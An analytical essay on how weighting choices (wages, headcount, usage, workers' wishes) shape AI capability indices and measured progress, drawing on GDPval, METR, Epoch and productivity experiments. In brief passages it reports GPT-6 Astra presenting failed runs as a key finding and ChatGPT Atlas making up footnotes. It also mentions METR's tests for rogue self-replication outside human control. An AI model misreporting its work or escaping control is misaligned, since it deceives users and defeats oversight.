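Prices rise faster for some households than for others because people buy different things. To get a single inflation figure, most statistical agencies in effect weight households by how much they spend. Economists call such an index plutocratic. A democratic index gives every household the same weight. Robert Martin, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, cites a 1959 work by S. J. Prais for the democratic version. The bureau's *Alternative approaches to CPI aggregation* (2001) compares the two methods to voting, where a plutocratic index gives each dollar a vote and a democratic index gives each household one.

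In symbols, if household h spends Eₕ and its cost of living rises by rₕ percent, then

plutocratic inflation = Σ (Eₕ / E) × rₕ

democratic inflation = Σ rₕ / H

where E is total spending and H is the number of households. Suppose one household spends $90,000 a year and its costs rise by 2 percent, while another spends $30,000 and its costs rise by 6 percent. Plutocratic inflation is 3 percent and democratic inflation is 4 percent.

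Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. Removing inflation from GDP requires plutocratic weights, because GDP is a sum of dollars. Democratic weights are better for measuring how rising prices affect ordinary households. Fisher (2005), in *Price Index Aggregation*, argues that the choice depends on value judgements about the distribution of income, and that neither method is satisfactory except in very special circumstances.

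The choice matters only if inflation varies with spending, just as capability weights matter only if progress is uneven. In US data for 1987 to 1997, the two indexes gave very similar results.

Weightings of AI skills also amount to voting rules.

| Weighting | What gets one vote | Who or what has the most say |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test items | Each item | Researchers who write many items |
| GDPval's headline score | Each task, with five per occupation | Small occupations on OpenAI's list |
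| Headcount | Each worker | Large occupations, whatever they pay |
| Wage bill | Each dollar of wages | Buyers of well-paid work |
| Value added | Each dollar of wages and profits | Industries with high pay or profits |
| Freelance value | Each dollar of project price | Clients with expensive projects |
| Usage share | Each conversation | Frequent users of one company's product |
| GDPx | Each field | SemiAnalysis, which chose the fields |

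A household's weight in a price index comes from its own spending, whereas an occupation's wage bill comes from what other people spend on its work. A nurse's weight, for example, depends on what patients, insurers and governments pay for nursing. Weighting by headcount instead would remove the influence of money, but it would give more influence to nurses as workers, not to patients.

### Care aides and software developers

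Home health and personal care aides help older, ill and disabled people with everyday needs such as washing and eating. They were the largest US occupation in May 2024, according to Home Health Line's *Home health aides among largest occupations in the U.S* (2025). *Home Health and Personal Care Aides salary*, which tabulates the official survey, gives their number as 3,988,140 and their mean pay as $34,990. The table compares them with software developers, using headcount and total pay figures from the work on GDPval.

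| | Care aides | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 3.99 million | 1.65 million |
| Mean annual pay | $34,990 | about $145,000 |
| Wage bill | $140 billion | $239 billion |
| Share of US employment | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Share of US wages | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Weighting by headcount gives aides 2.4 times the weight of developers. Weighting by wage bill reverses the order and gives developers 1.7 times the weight of aides, with each developer counting as much as four aides.

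Suppose an index covers only developers and aides, and a new model gains 20 points on developers' work and 2 points on aides' work. The index rises by 7.3 points if it is weighted by headcount and by 13.4 points if it is weighted by wage bill.

Newer data are unlikely to undo the reversal. Wagedex's *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* puts aides' median pay in 2025 at about $36,000, up from $34,900, but their average pay would have to rise by 71 percent, with no change for developers, for the two wage bills to match.

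The aides' wage bill is probably too high, because the official annual figure multiplies the mean hourly wage of $16.82 by 2,080 hours, which is full-time, year-round work, and many aides work part time. PHI (2025), an organisation that campaigns for better care jobs, reports median annual earnings of just under $26,000 for direct care workers, a group that also includes nursing assistants. If aides earned $26,000 on average, their wage bill would be about $104 billion. Headcount has a similar flaw, because it counts someone who works ten hours a week the same as someone who works forty. Counting hours worked would avoid both problems.

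Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, used language models and human checks to produce 480 questions about the rules and procedures of 116 occupations, such as the safe limit for anaesthetic gas in a veterinary clinic. Weighting the occupations by wage bill, rather than taking a plain average, barely changed the ranking of 15 AI models. But the plain average already partly reflected wage bills, because the researchers had aimed to give each broad group of occupations questions in proportion to its wage bill. They also compared the models at only one point in time, and a stable ranking is little evidence that the size of a gain would be stable too.

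### Work that has no wage

If a daughter washes and feeds her father, her work adds nothing to any wage bill, but the same hours count if she pays an aide to do it. Wage weights therefore make a skill count for more when families pay for it than when they do the work themselves.

Statisticians estimate unpaid work with time-use surveys, which ask people how they spent a day. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework a day, equivalent to two billion people working eight-hour days. At minimum wages, this work would be worth about 9 percent of world GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that counting household production would have raised the country's GDP by 26 percent in 2010.

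These values depend heavily on the wage that statisticians choose. Suppose a surgeon earns $150 an hour, a shop assistant earns $15, and each spends ten hours looking after a parent. At an aide's hourly wage, the care is worth about $168 either way. At the carers' own wages, the surgeon's care is worth $1,500 and the shop assistant's $150, although the parents received the same help. Using an aide's wage avoids that result but builds the low pay of care work into the value of unpaid care.

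An AI assistant can help a family keep track of medicines, compare care homes or appeal against an insurer's decision, though it can't do physical care such as lifting someone out of bed. Usage weights count this unpaid planning and paperwork only if the family asks an assistant for help.

Most of these weightings also leave out work outside the United States. O*NET describes American jobs, while GDPval and the Vals Index use American GDP. Farming employs roughly a quarter of the world's workers but under 2 percent of American ones, so advice on crop disease gets far less weight than it would if tasks were weighted by the number of workers worldwide.

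Adding other countries' wage bills would help only a little. Ten million farm workers who each earn $2,000 a year have a combined wage bill of $20 billion, the same as that of 138,000 American software developers. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries would raise the farm workers' weight, but each would probably still count for far less than a developer.

### What pay does and doesn't reveal

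Economists could reasonably reply that wages carry information no committee could easily collect. An employer who pays a developer about $70 an hour could have bought four hours of an aide's time instead, and so presumably expects the developer's hour to be worth at least $70. If AI saves that hour, it frees someone whom other employers would also pay about $70, whereas saving an aide's hour frees a less scarce worker. Aides typically need a high school diploma and short training on the job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, so employers can recruit more fairly quickly.

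A wage reflects only the value of the last hour of work bought, so low pay for care work doesn't mean that care is unimportant. Anyone who rejects wages as weights also has to value several hundred occupations by some other method, and the result would reflect that person's own priorities.

The argument for weighting by market prices is strongest for forecasts of GDP. GDP counts what people pay, so a forecaster should use market prices even if they are unfair.

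Wage-bill weighting is weaker as a claim about worth, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. A wealthy club member may pay $50 to have someone arrange a golf trip, while a widow on a small pension can afford only $10 for help with a bath. The higher price doesn't show that the trip matters more. Fisher's point about income distribution applies to AI here, since wage-bill weights take the present distribution of money as given.

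Aides' wages are also a poor signal because they depend partly on state budgets, not just on what families pay. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for much of the country's home care. PHI found that 36 percent of direct care workers live in low-income households. The government projects 739,800 more jobs for aides between 2024 and 2034, or about 74,000 a year. Wagedex gives 765,800 openings a year, so about nine in ten must come from people retiring or leaving the occupation. That is consistent with pay being too low to keep people, though many would leave such physically demanding work even if it paid more.

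Pay can also overstate what work is worth to society. A trader who beats a rival to a deal by a millisecond may earn a fortune, but much of that profit is money the rival would otherwise have made. GDPx includes quantitative trading among its fields.

### Asking workers what they want automated

Wages and usage reveal preferences indirectly, but Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford asked workers directly in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They built a database called WORKBank from the answers of 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The tasks came from O*NET, and all can be done on a computer. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), after thinking about how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do the tasks.

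Workers favoured automating 46.1 percent of the tasks, as measured by an average rating above 3. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks passed that mark. Several people in those jobs said they would welcome help organising their work but wanted to do the creative part themselves.

Workers' desire to have tasks automated correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of what AI could do, with a rank correlation of 0.17. Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones based on whether desire and capability were high or low, then used a language model to match startups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks. Of these matches, 41.0 percent were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate, which Shao and colleagues call a critical mismatch.

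"Mismatch" is a little strong, because the average number of startups per task did not differ significantly between the zones. Investors seem to have paid no attention to workers' wishes, rather than going against them. The startups did cluster by occupation, mostly in software development and business analysis, much as benchmarks do.

The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of Claude usage in December 2024 and January 2025, which is not necessarily a low share. Ten occupations are about 1 percent of the 1,016 in O*NET, so 1.26 percent would be low only if these ten employ unusually many people or do a lot of work that suits a chatbot.

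A benchmark designer could turn the ratings into capability weights. Suppose two tasks have equal wage bills, and workers rate their desire to automate them at 4.5 and 1.5. If AI gains 10 points on the first task and 30 on the second, weighting by wages gives an overall gain of 20 points, while weighting in proportion to desire gives 15. The second calculation is valid only if a rating of 4 expresses twice the desire of a rating of 2, which nobody has shown.

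Workers also have their own interests. They were less willing to hand over tasks when they feared losing their jobs, whereas a customer might welcome a cheaper service. Tasks averaged at most about eight ratings each, from people the team recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. The study did not cover care aides' physical work.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement each task needed, on a five-level scale. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted the middle level, an equal partnership. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test whether AI can replace a worker by giving it one attempt at the whole job, so they would miss an improvement that made AI a better partner but no better on its own.

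### Weighting AI research for a forecast

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will speed up its own development has good reason to ignore wage shares. Suppose 20,000 AI researchers earn $500,000 each. Together they earn $10 billion, or about 0.1 percent of US wages. If AI's score on all their work rose from 0 to 100, a wage-weighted index would rise by about 0.1 points. But if that new ability made AI research several times faster, AI could improve sooner at every other kind of work, and the researchers' pay doesn't reflect those later gains.

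OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October, agents working without human help finished 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

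An index limited to research still depends on its weights. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. If four fifths of the assigned work is writing such code and the rest is monitoring, the overall rate is 35.8 percent. If researchers learn to delegate more monitoring and it grows to three fifths of the total, the rate rises to 57.4 percent without any change in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the reported rise could be due to a different mix of tasks.

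The best weights for a forecast depend on what slows research down. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities that Epoch AI modelled on O*NET. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the tokens, so weighting by tokens would give it almost no weight. But people still set the company's research priorities, and OpenAI expects the activities that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Planning should therefore get much more weight than its share of tokens.

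Anthropic weights tasks by human working time instead. By that measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Weighting by time at least counts planning in proportion to the hours people spend on it. But Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

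OpenAI also values its agents' work in dollars. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's own list prices, but EconoTimes notes that a switch to more expensive models can raise that figure. A survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring what the agents are worth to researchers. Given a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the best agents. These answers imply that one percent of the computing power is worth as much to them as about 1.3 percent of the staff.

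METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relies less on the companies' own accounts. METR (2026) explains that it built its main set of tasks around the skills that research and software engineering require, without trying to represent the wider economy. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. That figure gives no weight to research with vaguer goals, which may be what limits progress.

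### Dangerous abilities

Wages and usage are even less relevant to someone studying how AI could harm people. Nobody reports a salary for helping to build a biological weapon, so the skill has no wage bill. Usage records may also be empty, because some threats can arise before a company releases a model. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max concentrated on two such threats, the automation of AI research and rogue replication, in which AI systems copy themselves and keep running outside human control.

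A safety researcher would look at the highest score, or at whether any score passes its threshold, because an average can rank the more dangerous model lower. Suppose any one of four abilities would be enough to cause a disaster once its score passed 80. A model with scores of 10, 10, 10 and 90 would then be more dangerous than one with 40 on all four, although its average is 30 rather than 40.

### Companies with something to sell

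Many of the organisations that choose the weights have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI created GDPval, sells models that the benchmark ranks, and reports on its own research. Low scores can help Scale AI and Mercor by showing customers what their models still lack. Anthropic's usage figures leave out people who use other assistants instead.

A commercial interest doesn't make a result wrong. OpenAI's first GDPval results put a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, ahead of all of OpenAI's own. Commercial interests are more likely to affect what a company chooses to measure than to produce false scores, and the effect may not be deliberate. A company that sells coding agents, for example, has engineers who understand coding, customers who ask about it and plenty of data on it.

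Companies that measure their own research have incentives both to overstate and to understate their progress, because rapid progress may attract investors but may also bring calls for regulation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor the company's measurements. OpenAI has called for all AI laboratories to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

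Publishing the results for each task gives outsiders a stronger check, because they can apply their own weights. Zeinali and colleagues could reweight GDPval because OpenAI had released 220 of its tasks. Outsiders can't do the same with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

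## How the measured pace of progress depends on the weights

Outsiders with results for each task can try different weights, but this will change the measured pace only if AI has improved faster at some tasks than at others. Headline scores from 2025 and 2026 seem to show that the rates differ greatly. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a research benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable scored 74.2 percent. Scores on two prominent work benchmarks rose by fewer points.

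| Benchmark | Kind | Early best score | Later best score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Research | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 66 points |
| GDPval, win-or-tie rate | Work | 47.6% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) | 26 points |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | Work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 39 points |

Which of the three improved fastest depends on how we measure improvement. The exam gained the most points, but it took 22 months, so it gained about 3 points a month, the same as the Remote Labor Index and less than GDPval's 5. The Remote Labor Index improved by far the most relative to its starting score, with its best score rising more than sixteenfold, compared with about ninefold for the exam. The share of failures that disappeared was largest on the exam, at 72 percent, compared with 50 percent on GDPval and 40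 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of weights, because the benchmarks differ in much more than their subject. The exam's questions have short answers that a grader can check against a key, while a freelance project may require a set of animations that a client would accept. Fable scored 74.2 percent on the exam with access to tools. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with a professional who does that kind of work, but nobody is an expert in all the exam's fields, so 74 percent is probably far above what any one person would score.

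Tests also stop measuring progress once scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. A better model could barely raise either score. An index that weights these tests heavily will therefore show progress slowing even if models keep improving at mathematics and reasoning.

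To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers have to keep the models, tasks and graders the same, as the reweightings of GDPval and the Vals Index did. GLM 5.2's GDPval score moved by only 0.2 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 fell from first to eighth on the Vals Index.

### Three work benchmarks in February 2026

Work benchmarks differ from one another almost as much as they differ from academic exams. Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

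| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than it needs | Only what the task needs |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | AI checks it against a list of facts | People compare it with a professional's work |

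Task length might explain why the Remote Labor Index had the lowest score, but it can't explain the gap between the other two benchmarks. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three, yet the best model scored 44 points lower on them than on GDPval. Part of that gap may be because Mercor's experts revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for AI. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

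The software around the models also affects their scores. APEX-Agents gives a model 79 tools to manage, many of which are wrappers for common Python packages that the model could probably use better directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain coding agent would score higher.

GDPval may get easier over time. About 5 percent of its public tasks are set at a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. One of them, for example, is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. If a model went from failing all of these tasks to passing them, its score would rise by about 5 points even if the model itself had not improved.

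Pooling the three scores also requires weights. A plain average is 36 percent. Weighting each benchmark by the average time its tasks take a person gives 18 percent, because the long freelance projects get most of the weight. Weighting by price could raise the figure again. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the roughly $600 that clients paid for an average freelance project. None of these averages means much when the graders and tools differ, but they show how much hours and dollars can differ as weights.

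### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tried to test models on work closer to real jobs by giving them its own staff's tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three that its researcher Anson Ho tested in February. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of a complex economic model, but many of the predictions came out wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of a finished article into a newsletter editor, then made up the footnotes.

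Epoch expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 percent of the items on the rubric Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models submitted.

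In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made this mistake would have wasted the experiment, even if the rest of the report was tidy.

The number of rubric items for each skill also acts as an implied weight. Suppose a task has 20 items, 13 on calculation and presentation and 7 on judgement. A model that meets only the first 13 scores 65 percent. If judgement made up half of the total weight, the same work would score 50 percent. Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be earning their points on the easier items.

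The average also excludes a basic chart-making task. Epoch removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task hides some of the progress, as it did when Vals AI dropped saturated tests.

Epoch's November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models, and again none met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether a model equals a human depends partly on which human it is compared with. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general benchmark index. The index therefore reflects little of the difference in how well they do Epoch's work.

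The best average score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, if the two reports' scores are comparable, which is uncertain. The number of tasks that Epoch could hand over completely stayed at zero. Employers who can use a good draft would therefore see rapid progress, but those who need finished work would see none yet.

### METR's time horizon for software tasks

METR measures progress in human working time instead of points. Its main figure, the 50 percent time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues. METR records how long skilled people take on each task and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

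Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third. The measured horizon therefore depends on which tasks are in the test.

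In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. This shortened the measured doubling time of the time horizon from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, raising the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was faster.

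METR also changed its testing software and re-estimated only some of the models, but it thinks the change in trend probably comes from a slightly different mix of task difficulty. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the difference may be noise. All of this happened within one narrow area of work, since both task sets consist mainly of automatically scored software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

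METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. Ho noted that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figure but were growing at about the same rate. When growth rates are the same across fields, the weights affect how capable AI looks today but not how fast it improves. Suppose the horizon is 300 minutes for software and 5 minutes for computer use, and both double every six months. Their geometric average is 199 minutes if software has a weight of 0.9 and 39 minutes if the weights are equal, but it doubles every six months in both cases.

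METR updated its tasks again in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

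The update also included work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. A forecaster who gives judgement a large weight therefore has good reason to expect slower progress than the headline trend implies.

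Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend badly overstates what AI can do in real research. Naam used Epoch's general index to estimate that the best models in September would have had a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks at 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratio was only 33.

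The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though the 26.7 hours was converted from another index, not measured directly. But the comparison looks as bleak as it does partly because it requires 80 percent reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents still completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful to someone who can check the results and discard the failures, but a user who can't check them may need far more than 80 percent reliability.

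### Workers' ratings of thousands of tasks

A fairer test of whether gains are uneven would use the same grading scale for many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. In the study, 41 language models attempted realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks, and people with experience of the work gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits, even if it is only minimally sufficient.

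Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent to just over 70 percent. The pace was similar for tasks of other lengths, with success rates rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks that take a person between five minutes and 24 hours. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts across job families, with a few exceptions.

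These figures replace those in the first version of the study, from March, which had about 17,000 ratings. In that version, Mertens and colleagues estimated that success on tasks of three to four hours had risen from about 50 to 65 percent. The curve in the July version implies a rise from about 58 to 68 percent for those tasks. The larger sample cut the estimated gain by about a third, a bigger change than many reweightings would make.

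The weights have little effect when scores are this even. US wage data allow a rough check for nine job families, from management and healthcare to legal work. Their average success rate is 57.4 percent when weighted equally, 58.5 percent when weighted by number of ratings, and 58.7 percent when weighted by wage bill. These rates pool old and new models, so they don't measure gains. But if gains are also similar across these families, no choice of weights among them can change the measured pace by much.

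The evenness partly comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They used GPT-4 to remove tasks where AI seemed unlikely to cut the time needed by at least 10 percent, which excludes purely physical work. Each request also contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. The 68 percent success rate for construction covers written tasks such as estimates and reports, so it can't be applied to the industry's whole wage bill. If an index also included bricklaying, gains would be uneven again and the weights would matter more.

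### Why similar doubling times can hide different gains

Mertens and colleagues also expressed their results as a doubling time, as METR does, and got 2.7 months. METR's January figure for models released since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months. The doubling times are similar, but success rates rise at very different speeds in the two studies.

The doubling time depends on how steeply success falls with task length. Among the worker-rated tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate from 60 percent to about 53. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, it was four times as steep, which implies a fall from 60 percent to about 34. On a flat curve, a small improvement in success greatly increases the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so the doubling time is short.

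At these rates, if a model completes one of METR's software tasks half the time, models a year newer would complete it about 79 percent of the time. For one of the worker-rated tasks, the figure would be only 59 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines METR's newer trend with the slope of its older data. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is easier to interpret for someone deciding whether to delegate a task.

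Mistakes in the reported task times could explain the flatter curve only if the typical time were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which seems implausible. METR's shortest tasks don't seem to explain the difference either, since removing them barely changed METR's slope. The most likely explanation is that the work differs. Many software tasks need a long chain of correct steps, and one bug can ruin the result, whereas a manager might accept a long report with a weak paragraph.

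### Time saved in an experiment

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how much people gain from better models. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks such as revising a report on a company's expansion or analysing the results of a trial. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, with another $15 for work that experts graded highly.

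Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8 percent. The reduction was 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing tasks. It was 4.8 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, for tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

Both kinds of task were part of one experiment, so they show the effect of weights much better than a comparison of separate benchmarks would. The annual time saving is 9.5 percent with a weight of 0.8 on analysis and writing, and 6 percent with a weight of 0.2. The second trend is very uncertain, so the true gap may be smaller or larger. Participants used the AI through a chat window with little access to tools. Today's agents can operate the software themselves, so the gap may have narrowed.

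The type of work also affects how much extra training compute helps. Ten times as much compute cut the time on these professional tasks by about 6 percent. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported an earlier experiment with 300 translators, in which the same increase made them 12.3 percent faster. An index made up mostly of translation would therefore show about twice the return on compute as one made up mostly of these professional tasks.

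Merali attributes 56 percent of the annual time saving to compute and 44 percent to better methods. The calculation starts with the total annual reduction, 0.083 on a logarithmic scale. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, and a tenfold increase reduced time by 0.061, so compute accounts for

log₁₀(6.1) × 0.061 ≈ 0.048

a year. The remaining 0.035 goes to methods. These figures actually give 58 and 42 percent, which is the split in the paper's discussion.

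A difference of two points hardly matters, because the estimate of compute's effect is so imprecise. Its p-value was about 0.31, so the 95 percent interval for compute's share of the gain runs from below zero to above 100 percent. Newer models also tend to use more compute, and the compute trend doesn't seem to adjust for release date, so the estimate for compute may include some of the benefit of better methods. The experiment is good evidence that newer models save people more time, but weak evidence about how much of that gain comes from compute and how much from better methods.

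The measured pace also depends on whether the graded work comes from the AI alone or from people using it. When Merali had experts grade the models' own answers to the analysis and writing tasks, the average grade rose by half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They may have edited good answers badly, or had little reason to aim higher once their work qualified for the bonus.

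Merali extrapolates from the time savings to a 20 percent rise in US productivity over ten years, using the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu. That figure is probably too high even if the trend continues, because the calculation treats a 175 percent increase in workers' productivity as the proportion of cost saved, which can't exceed 100 percent. Someone 2.75 times as productive saves 64 percent of the time, and using that figure instead gives a rise of about 7 percent.

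### How weights change effective compute

Effective compute also depends on the weights, because researchers have to choose how to calculate a score before they can ask how much compute would match it. Suppose two skills each gain 10 points from every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new training method adds 10 points to the first skill and 2 points to the second with no extra compute.

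If the first skill has a weight of w, the method raises the index by

10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

points. A tenfold increase in compute raises the index by 10 points whatever the weights, so the method's compute-equivalent gain is

10^((2 + 8w)/10)

| Weight on the first skill | Gain in the index | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 points | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 points | 5.8 |
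| 1 | 10 points | 10 |

With a weight of 0.7 on the first skill, the method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 5.8 (10^0.76). With a weight of 0.2, it is equivalent to multiplying compute by only 2.3 (10^0.36). The difference would grow if a forecaster assumed one such method every year. If physical compute also grew 6.1-fold a year, as in Merali's sample, effective compute would grow 35-fold a year with the first weight and 14-fold with the second. A forecaster using the first weight would expect a thousandfold increase in effective compute in just under two years, while one using the second would expect it in a little over two and a half.

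Skills may also respond differently to compute, which brings the weights in a second time. If skill i gains cᵢ points from ten times the compute and mᵢ points from the new method, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢcᵢ)

The weights have no effect if the method improves every skill in the same proportion as compute does. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to coding and 4 points to care coordination, and the method adds 5 and 2. The method is then equivalent to half of a tenfold step on both skills, or 3.2 times the compute, for any weights.

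The condition is different for an ordinary index, where weights stop mattering when the skills gain the same number of points. In the example of coding and care coordination, the method adds 5 points to an index of coding alone and 2 to an index of care coordination alone, even though its compute-equivalent gain is the same for both skills. Two researchers who weight the skills differently could therefore agree on effective compute and still report different gains in the index.

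Moving weight from one skill to another changes the index's overall gain by the amount of weight moved times the difference between the two skills' gains. Moving 0.3 of the weight between skills that gained 10 and 9 points changes the overall gain by 0.3 points. If the skills gained 40 and 2 points, the same move changes it by 11.4 points. The text-based tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied are closer to the first case. InstructGPT is an extreme example of the second, since it made a very large gain on following instructions and none on many other tests.
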